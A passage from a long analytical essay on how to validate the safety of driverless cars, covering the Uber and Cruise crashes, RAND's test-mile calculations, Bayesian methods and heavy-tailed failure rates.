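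Both cars failed partly because a rule assumed that another part of the system would give it reliable output. Uber's rule for predicting paths depended on a label that stayed the same, and Cruise's rule for responding to collisions depended on an accurate position. Those outputs could be good enough on most trips and still fail when someone was pushing a bicycle or lying against the bumper. Testing each part separately could easily miss this problem. Engineers would have to test an end-to-end network to find out whether it kept track of people.

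### Would a test list have included them?

A test list for Tempe should have included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night. Uber knew about the danger, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them on the job. After the crash, the British research centre Thatcham Research sent a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model. The Volvo's own emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed. Uber could have run a similar test on its software before March 2018.

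Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, which would come to some 560,000 miles, without exposing the problem clearly enough to get it fixed. Whenever an operator braked for a jaywalker, or the jaywalker waited for the car, the trip ended without a crash whether or not the software had predicted the crossing. To learn anything from those encounters, Uber would have had to check what its software was about to do in each one.

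Whether engineers could have anticipated the San Francisco crash depends on how specifically it is described. No reasonable list of hazards would include a woman whom another car throws into the lane, and who lands too close for the lidar to see her properly, with one leg raised, together with a mapping error. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". It is much easier to think of "the car hits a person, who ends up underneath it". Cruise's engineers had considered that the car might hit people, since they had written a protocol for it.

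Even so, the easier entry might not have exposed the fault. A tester could lay a dummy in front of the car, see the software correctly record a frontal impact, and mark the test as passed. Finding the fault would have required placing the dummy where it produced a misleading track, at a location where the software did not classify the car's lane as a place to stop.

The two crashes help to distinguish a foreseeable omission from an unknown unknown. A foreseeable omission is a failure type that developers could have listed from what they already knew but left out or did not guard against. An unknown unknown is one that nobody has listed or met, so no test exists for it. ISO 21448's category of unknown hazardous scenarios can contain both, because a scenario counts as unknown if developers have not identified it, even if they could have.

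Herzberg's crossing was a foreseeable omission. The exact sequence in San Francisco was about as close to an unknown unknown as a crash investigation is likely to find, but the failure to keep the car still after it hit someone was also a foreseeable omission. Koopman and Widen say Cruise tried to present the dragging as an event nobody could have foreseen. They object that moving the car without first locating the injured person was dangerous regardless. I think they are right, because Cruise did not need to foresee how the woman would end up there to know that the car should stay where it was.

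### Were these just ordinary engineering faults?

One could object that poor safety engineering at Uber and Cruise explains the crashes without a theory of tacit knowledge, and that a competent review would have caught the faults.

Much of the Tempe crash supports the objection. Uber turned off a working braking system without fully replacing what it did, relied on a single operator whom it hardly supervised, and chose not to have the car brake hard when braking could only soften a collision. A reviewer could have questioned those decisions without any special insight into human driving. Discarding an object's history each time its label changed also looks like a plain design error once someone writes it down.

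The mislabelled lane edge in San Francisco was an ordinary data error, and Koopman argues that any such system has to cope with errors in its map. A reviewer could also have asked what the car would do if it misjudged the location of an impact, or why it could move without approval from remote staff after hitting something that might be a person. By early November, a month after the crash, Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

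The objection is weaker for perception problems. A reviewer who can tell engineers to keep an object's history still cannot tell them how to recognise every person with a bicycle or track someone tumbling off the roof of another car. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash.

Some of the bad rules also had sensible purposes. Uber paused braking because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Cars that stop and stay put can be dangerous too, and Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. To set such a rule well, engineers need to know how often each danger occurs, and they have the least data on the rare ones.

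Quick fixes are also poor evidence that the faults were easy to find. Investigators know which assumptions to examine after a crash, but a reviewer working beforehand has to pick out the dangerous ones from a great many harmless ones, and some assumptions seem too obvious to write down. Uber's simulation showed that its new software could handle Herzberg's crossing, but not how many similar mistakes remained.

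The objection explains much of both crashes, and better practice would probably have prevented the death in Tempe. But even a good review doesn't establish a bound on the system's error rate.

Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Under the 3 / r rule, five million miles without such an injury would support an upper limit of only about one per 1.7 million miles, even if the software and conditions had never changed. Those miles would also have contained no example of what the car did after injuring a pedestrian.

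## RAND's calculation of how many test miles are needed

Cruise's five million miles were too few to reveal much about pedestrian injuries, and deaths are even rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

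Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used this rate as their benchmark for human drivers.

### A test with no deaths

The simplest test allows no deaths, so the 3 / r rule gives the number of miles needed for 95% confidence. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

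By the same rule, Google's 1.3 million miles without a death gave an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

RAND's most quoted figure, 275 million miles, is also its most optimistic, because a single death means failing the test. Under the Poisson model, a system exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing. A system twice as safe would pass only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

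### Measuring the rate, or an improvement on it

If testers expect some deaths, they can estimate the death rate by counting them. For x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√x, or 1.96 / √x as a share of the total. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers takes even longer. If H is the human death rate and λ the system's lower rate, the distance is

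n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a system that is no better than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives a system that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. The result is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 124 at the human rate and 99 at the lower rate, and luck alone could easily shift either number by ten. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, which omits the 0.842 and so leaves the better system with only an even chance of passing. With both values included, the distance for a 5% improvement rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the imagined fleet nearly 10,000 years.

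Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles. The table shows the distances for all three at 95% confidence and how long 100 cars would need to drive them.

| What testers count (human rate per 100 million miles) | To show a rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur in the test | To measure the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success |
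|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The time needed to drive the test miles depends on the size of the fleet. In a newspaper commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has in effect already launched. If its system were twice as dangerous as human drivers, we would expect six deaths in those six weeks. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Slashdot's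 *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), and they drove those miles in service.

Kalra and Paddock also simplified the calculation by treating the human rate as known and fixed. The human death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and any further fall makes the target for a new system stricter. Excluding motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, would also make the target stricter. The human crash rate is even less certain, because counting unreported crashes would roughly double it, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

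Testing a system against Britain's legal standard of a careful and competent driver would take more miles. If such drivers caused deaths at half the average rate, for example, the system would have to drive 550 million miles without a death to pass.

### Earlier work on aircraft software

RAND's argument was already familiar to people who study software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

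At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving is one per 3.7 million hours, so the target is some 2,700 times less strict than the one in Butler and Finelli's example. A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to test for deaths, whereas no test programme could run for enough hours to test for the rate in their example.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could avoid the long test by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but they would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to cause a failure. The bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the last.

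Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once per million inputs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independent versions would have had. A car with two perception networks could have a similar problem, since networks trained on the same recordings may miss the same pedestrian.

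### An even chance of another run as long

Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also addressed the problem in their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a system that has run for a long time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

To derive this, suppose that before the test every failure rate from zero upwards seems equally likely. After m miles without a failure, Bayes' rule gives each rate r a weight proportional to e^(−rm), so high rates become less plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving a further s miles over those weights gives

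P(no failure in the next s miles) = m / (m + s)

When s equals m, the chance is one half. After 275 million miles without a death, a fleet would therefore have an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. To have a 95% chance of driving the next 100 million miles without a death, it would first need 1.9 billion death-free miles.

This is consistent with the 95% confidence in RAND's calculation, which is confidence that the death rate is below a limit. A system with a death rate below that limit can still kill someone in the next 275 million miles.

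The result also depends on the prior, which is what one believes about the rate before the test. Treating all rates as equally likely is quite pessimistic, though it sounds neutral. It gives 100,000 times as much weight to rates between one and two deaths per thousand miles as to all rates below one per 100 million. Nobody would put a car on the road if they took the higher range seriously. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on low rates and raises the chance of a second run of the same length without a death from 50% to 71%. Someone with good reason to expect a safe system could justify an even higher figure.

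### What prior evidence can add

Before road testing, developers have evidence from simulations and design reviews, and they may have fitted a simple backup system that can stop the car. RAND's calculation ignores all of this. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can take it into account, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the unjustified details can determine the answer.

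Littlewood, Strigini and several co-authors have since worked on a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor need only state a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence after the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's example. Suppose developers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than the human rate and are 90% confident, before any road testing, that they have achieved it. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above the human rate H. A system there is unacceptable, but it is also as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. If ε is the developers' target rate, then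 after n miles without a death

odds that the system is at least as safe as human drivers = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^((H − ε)n)

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. The imagined fleet could drive that distance in just over three years.

Zhao and colleagues also worked out the case of 10% initial confidence. The 50% and 95% rows below come from the same formula.

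| Confidence before road testing | Death-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3 years |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly RAND's figure, while one who starts with 95% needs no road test. The method lets the assessor substitute prior confidence for test miles, but it doesn't extract more information from each mile.

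That belief is hard to support. A death rate a hundred times lower than the human one means one death every 9.2 billion miles, and testing for it directly would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, so developers would have to argue for the belief from the system's design. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a backup system that contains no machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. They would base the initial confidence on the share of similar systems that turned out to have no dangerous faults. They acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify beliefs this strong.

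The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco are a reason for caution about backups. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the Tempe crash, and Cruise's car in San Francisco stopped but then moved again. A simple backup can stop a car, but it also has to determine when to stop and when it is safe to move again. Both are perception problems, the kind developers use machine learning to solve.

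A death during testing can also cancel the reduction in required miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a fleet with one death would have to drive to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. It would need 1.15 billion miles if all rates were treated as equally likely at the start, and 3.9 billion under the conservative method with 90% initial confidence. The conservative figure is higher because, in the least favourable case, the 90% is confidence that the system is nearly perfect, and a death is strong evidence against that.

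Betschinske and colleagues rated the threats to the validity of Bayesian methods from minor to serious. For driving systems, much depends on whether an outsider would accept the initial confidence. A developer's own claim of 90% confidence shouldn't count for much without a record of how often such estimates have proved right.

### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. A fleet of 100 cars would have to run the same software version for 12.5 years to finish RAND's shortest test for deaths. By then the version would be long obsolete, and the developer would have left known faults unfixed for years.

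Developers usually respond that the old miles should still count because updates make the system safer. Zhao and colleagues object that a trend of improvement doesn't show that every update made the system safer. Cars on the road run the latest version, and if that update made the system worse, a forecast based on the trend won't show it until failures start to occur.

They also calculated how much the old miles are worth. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the assumptions above. How many more death-free miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

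- With complete certainty, it needs none.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million miles.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, even though the assessor now has more evidence, because they start from a weaker belief about the new version. They had 90% confidence in a very low death rate for the old version, based on its design, but have only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If they can justify the original belief for the new version too, the requirement is 69 million miles again.

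A 1% doubt about an update therefore requires 19 million miles of driving, which would take the imagined fleet more than ten months. Engineers can reduce the doubt by rerunning old tests and simulations on the new software, but those cover known failures, and an update can introduce new ones.

The same mathematics applies when a car moves to a new city or season. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) gave the example of a car that drives in one city in winter and then in summer. They assumed that difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. They kept the software fixed and left updates to future work.

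A fleet can also have a large national mileage total but have driven little in a particular city. Austin accounted for only 6.3% of Waymo's driverless miles through December 2025, according to figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Most of these formulas also assume that miles are independent, although cars that run the same software can fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure directly follows another. This makes the calculation more realistic, but assessors must also justify a belief about that chance.

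### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Within days of RAND's report, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) noted that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He read RAND's graph as requiring about a million miles to show a crash rate no worse than the human one. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

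The figure is too low in practice because it assumes no crashes, and other drivers will sometimes hit even a car that drives perfectly. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to require a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

Bishop's main point still holds. Under RAND's formula, it would take roughly 6.5 million miles to show that a system halves the rate of reported crashes, but about 1.1 billion to show that it halves the rate of deaths. Consistent with this, Kusano and colleagues found lower rates of injury and police-reported crashes for Waymo after 7.1 million driverless miles, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts. Regulators can therefore learn whether a system crashes unusually often long before they can measure its death rate, and they should use that information.

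Estimating deaths from crashes requires another assumption. American drivers cause about one death per 174 reported crashes, and a driving system that halved crashes would halve deaths only if it had the same ratio. A system with 95 crashes per 100 million miles, half the human rate, but one death per 60 crashes would cause 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 50% more than human drivers. This could happen if the system was very good at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at 40 mph.

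The ratio probably differs, because driving systems have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that Waymo's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. As these crashes become rarer, other types make up a larger share of the total, and the average crash could become milder or more severe.

Failure records are more useful when they separate different kinds of failure, because a combined count can mislead even a careful assessor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled a safety monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They found that if the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, attempts to use the log conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

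Engineers can also use the speed and angle of each impact to estimate how likely it was to kill someone. This extracts more information from minor crashes, but only about the kinds of crash that have already happened, so a fleet that has never hit a pedestrian at speed has no such impacts to analyse. Measuring directly what share of a system's crashes are fatal, to within 20%, would require observing about 96 fatal crashes, which would take about as many miles as measuring the death rate itself.

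## Koopman's billion-mile example

In RAND's calculation, test driving only measures a failure rate, but developers also use it to find and fix faults. How much this helps depends on whether a system's failures come from a few fairly common types or from many rare ones. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary driving systems.

Koopman's example has two systems that each fail dangerously once per million miles. One has 100 failure types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both systems drive a billion test miles, which Koopman put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Engineers fix each failure type as soon as it appears, and every fix works.

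A failure type with rate r per mile has a chance of e^(−rm) of not appearing in m miles. After a billion miles, each type in the 100-type system has a chance of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, of not having appeared, so the engineers have almost certainly found all 100. In the 100,000-type system, that chance is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. The engineers have fixed about 995 types, some 99,000 remain, and the car still fails about once every 1.01 million miles.

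| Test miles | 100-type system: types found | Miles per failure afterwards | 100,000-type system: types found | Miles per failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 1.1 million | 10 | 1.0001 million |
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.001 million |
| 300 million | 95 | 20 million | 300 | 1.003 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | 22 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |
| 100 billion | 100 | Practically no failures | 63,000 | 2.7 million |

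Cutting the failure rate by 90% in the system with 100,000 types of failure would take 230 billion miles of driving, about as far as all American drivers travel in a month.

The 100,000-type system has a heavy tail, meaning that much of its risk comes from a very large number of failure types that are each very rare. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* describes the usual way of developing these cars as "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail could keep this method from ever producing an acceptably safe car. It proposes building cars that can detect when they encounter something new and stay safe anyway.

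### A bound that needs the number of faults

Koopman gave every type in a system the same failure rate, but real faults would have different rates. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) had already given a limit that holds for any mixture of rates. It assumes that engineers fix each fault perfectly when it first causes a failure, that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that the system's operating conditions stay the same.

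A fault with rate r survives t miles of testing with probability e^(−rt), so on average it contributes r e^(−rt) to the failure rate afterwards. Common faults contribute little because engineers have probably found them, and extremely rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst fault lies in between. To find it, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

e^(−rt) (1 − rt) = 0, so r = 1/t

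A fault with that rate contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and no other fault can contribute more. For N faults, therefore,

expected failure rate after t miles ≤ N / (e t)

This limits the average outcome, so it is weaker than a bound with 95% confidence, but it still shows how the required mileage grows with the number of faults. To bring the limit down to the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 34 million miles for every fault that could kill someone. Ten such faults would require 340 million miles, and 100,000 would require 3.4 trillion.

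After 100 million miles, the formula gives the 100-type system a limit of one failure per 2.7 million miles. The system fails at exactly that rate, because all its types then have the worst possible rate. For the 100,000-type system, the limit after a billion miles is one failure per 27,000 miles, which is far worse than the system's actual rate before testing. The formula isn't useful for that system until it has driven about 37 billion miles.

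Bishop and Bloomfield checked the formula against records from real programs. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the formula's minimum average, and a faulty correction caused the one that fell far short. Software for telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the formula's minimum, but its reliability dropped again after extensive use, apparently because new exchanges used it in ways that exposed new faults. A robotaxi company should expect a similar drop when it moves into another city.

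The formula gives no figure without a value for N. For ordinary software, Bishop and Bloomfield suggested estimating N by existing methods, for example from the length of the program, and in several of their checks they assumed 50% more faults than engineers had found. Nobody has a comparable method for a driving network, whose failure types depend on what the roads contain as well as on its training. Unknown unknowns therefore leave N unknown. Engineers can put an upper limit on the harm from each failure type they have not met, but they don't know how many of those limits to add up. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and fixing never improve the system.

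A test record can give a minimum for N but not a maximum. Rearranging the formula shows that N is at least e times the failure rate times the miles driven. After its billion miles, the 100,000-type system still fails 0.99 times per million miles, so it must have started with at least 2,700 faults.

### Estimating what the test has missed

Good–Turing estimation avoids the need for N, because it uses only the number of types seen exactly once and the size of the sample. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, set it out for a naturalist sampling animals of various species and credited the formula to Alan Turing. For a test fleet, it becomes

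failure rate of types not yet seen ≈ types seen exactly once / miles driven

The reason is similar to the derivation above. Over m miles, a type with rate r appears exactly once with probability rm e^(−rm). Dividing by m gives r e^(−rm), which is the type's average contribution to the combined rate of types not yet seen. Summing over all types shows that the two sides of the formula are equal on average, regardless of the rates or the number of types. Bishop and Bloomfield had to assume the worst about every fault, whereas here the total comes from the test record.

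To use the formula, engineers have to count repeat failures of the same type, but they won't see repeats if they fix each type when it first appears. To count them anyway, they could keep the original software running in the background on later drives and log what it would have done. Suppose they do this for the full billion miles, so that each system fails about 1,000 times.

- In the 100-type system, each type appears about ten times. The expected number seen exactly once is 0.05, and the estimate is about zero.
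- In the 100,000-type system, about 990 types appear once and five appear twice. The estimate is 990 per billion miles, or 0.99 per million.

Both figures match the failure rates that remain after all the fixes. A developer could also find out which kind of system it had after only 100 million miles, a tenth of the test. By then, each system would have failed about 100 times. In the 100-type system, only about 37 types would have appeared exactly once, while in the 100,000-type system almost every failure would be of a type seen only once.

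The method works reasonably well on ordinary software. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the paths through a program as species and the inputs to a testing tool as sampled animals. In trials on six programs, totaling more than eight months of running time, the estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as the tool ran more inputs. But software testers have far more data than a test fleet can collect. Google's testing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day.

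### Where the estimate can go wrong

Like RAND's calculation, the estimate applies only while driving conditions stay the same. It also depends on engineers noticing the failures, including any in which an operator prevents a crash, as Uber's operators in Tempe may have done.

Good wrote that the method works better when more species appear only once, so an estimate of zero deserves particular caution. Suppose the 100-type system also had thousands of extremely rare types that together caused one failure per 500 million miles. A billion-mile test would have a 14% chance of missing all of them, in which case the estimate would still be about zero.

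The most awkward requirement is that engineers sort failures into the right types. If they grouped all 100,000 types under 100 broad headings such as "missed a pedestrian at night", every heading would come up about ten times and the estimate would fall to zero, even though fixing one failure under a heading might not fix the others. If they treated every failure as unique, even the system with only 100 types would look hopeless.

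The choice of categories greatly affects how many scenes a dataset needs. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They calculated that a dataset needs about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories, or about 36,000 with 253, for 95% confidence that it contains every known category and any new one that makes up at least a thousandth of traffic. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

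Recording one event under several headings also causes problems. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which a single test run enters a new region of code and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. They avoid this by counting the runs that contain such elements instead of the elements. On real programs, a tester relying on the standard estimate would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping. For a car, the equivalent mistake would be to log one crash separately under rain, darkness and cyclists.

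The estimate also doesn't account for severity. The 990 types seen once could all involve scraped kerbs, or some could involve deaths. Engineers can count only fatal failures, but these are so rare that they would again need the hundreds of millions of miles that RAND estimated.

One example of a type of situation may not be enough for engineers to fix how the system handles it, either. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the estimate from situations a system has never encountered to include those it has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times. This estimate is probably more useful to a developer deciding whether a network has enough training data.

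### Evidence that the tail is heavy

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the 2018 slides but has since become more confident that the distribution is heavy-tailed. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a grand prize, even though it is the main reason people buy them. Driving has a practically unlimited supply of rare situations. Many are ordinary things in new combinations, and local customs and events keep adding more, such as residents reserving parking spaces with chairs or the chaos outside schools on the first day of term.

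Koopman also notes that companies still rely on remote staff after spending tens of billions of dollars, and takes this as an admission that they cannot train their cars for every situation. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company might want remote staff even if its cars had only a few types of failure left, since a stuck car blocks the road.

Older evidence from ordinary software shows that real faults can differ greatly in frequency. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also reported that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing the 100,000-type system over a similar stretch would have brought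 almost no improvement, so the command and control system lay somewhere between Koopman's two extremes.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that the structure of programs naturally produces a log-normal spread of failure rates. The logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, so some faults can be thousands of times as common as others. Such a system improves quickly while engineers remove its common faults, then much more slowly. Forecasters of driverless cars often ignored this pattern.

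*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out, however, that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car that has never encountered a sofa in the road may still brake for one. The roads contain a heavy tail of situations, but the failure rate depends on how many of them the system handles wrongly.

### How many types one fix removes

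The strongest reason for optimism is that a network can generalise. If retraining it on one failure also corrects related failures, engineers don't have to encounter each type of failure separately. Suppose the 100,000 types fall into groups of equal size, and fixing any member fixes its whole group.

| Types removed by each fix | Miles per failure after a billion test miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
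| 10 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 300 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 22 billion |

A little generalisation is therefore not enough. A fix that removes ten types at once would leave the failure rate almost unchanged. If each fix removed 1,000 types, the system would be identical to the one with 100 types.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a network could handle kinds of driving missing from its training data. Working partly at the carmaker Li Auto, they sorted recordings of human driving into 23 scenario types. They trained networks on 21 of them, leaving out steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the planned paths differed more from what human drivers did in the two missing types than in similar types from the training set. With two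 million examples, this gap nearly disappeared, and the network did better at avoiding highway obstacles than at some types it had trained on. Zheng and colleagues think it combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

This is evidence of generalisation, and it counts against treating every new combination as a new failure type. But the test compared planned paths with recorded ones and did not count dangerous failures. The combinations were also favourable, because the right response was roughly a blend of two familiar ones. In Koopman's two stop-sign scenes, by contrast, a small detail completely changes the right response. A network could blend skills well and still get such cases wrong one by one.

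Zheng and colleagues also tried to improve the network on two scenario types that it handled poorly. They roughly quadrupled the training examples for these types while keeping the total amount of data the same. The average path error fell by 33% for one type and 23% for the other. These improvements took relatively few extra examples in a dataset of two million, about 17,000 for the first type and 1,900 for the second. But the extra examples only reduced the errors, whereas the engineers in Koopman's example completely remove each type of failure the first time they see it.

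Adding data of every kind was less efficient. The average path error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In simulations where the car's decisions affected what happened next, the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the benefit of more data differed considerably between keeping in lane, changing lanes and turning. One would expect a heavy tail to slow improvement, but the limits of learning by imitation could also slow it, so these experiments don't establish the cause.

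### Fixes that fail or add new faults

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula can allow for fixes that don't work at first. If each fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, the limit becomes Nd/(et), which is five times as high when d is 5 as when d is 1. Koopman suspects that end-to-end networks are especially hard to correct once they have learned an unwanted behavior, and Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses may be an example.

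A fix can also make the car worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that engineers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the system for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. This matters most when the tail is heavy. In the 100,000-type system, the 995 successful fixes together remove about one failure per 100 million miles. A single bad fix that introduced a new failure at that rate would cancel out all 995, and the fleet would typically drive another 100 million miles before anyone saw that failure.

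Bishop and Bloomfield were less worried about this over the long term, because a fault introduced by a correction is subject to the same kind of limit as the others, counted from the date of the correction, and so makes little difference after enough further use. Their argument suits a program in which engineers change only a few lines. But retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations unrelated to the failure that prompted it. In the worst case, every fault is new after each update, and t in the formula goes back to zero.

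### Data that could settle the question

A developer could start by freezing one version of the software, running it in the background across the fleet for 100 million miles or more, and recording which failures recur. If most failures were repeats, that would suggest something like the 100-type system, while mostly new types would suggest a heavy tail.

That count depends on how engineers group the failures, so the developer would also need to measure how far fixes generalise. Suppose it has found 1,000 failure types. It could retrain the network on a random 500, then check how many of the other 500 have disappeared, using simulations that respond to the car's actions. In the 100,000-type system, none of the other 500 would disappear if each fix removed only one type. About 25 would disappear if each fix removed ten types, and about 200 if each removed 100. Rerunning scenarios that the old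 version had handled correctly would show some of the faults that retraining had added.

Both tests need old software versions and detailed recordings, which outsiders don't normally have. In 2018 Koopman called for companies to share their data on scenarios and obstacles and to submit to independent safety assessments. An assessor would also need data on failures that didn't lead to crashes, because with a heavy tail most types of failure will have appeared at most once.

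## Missed launch dates and the pace of improvement

Developers rarely publish data that would show how heavy the tail is, but they have announced many launch dates. Here are some of the best-known dates and what happened in each case.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | Some suburbs of Phoenix |
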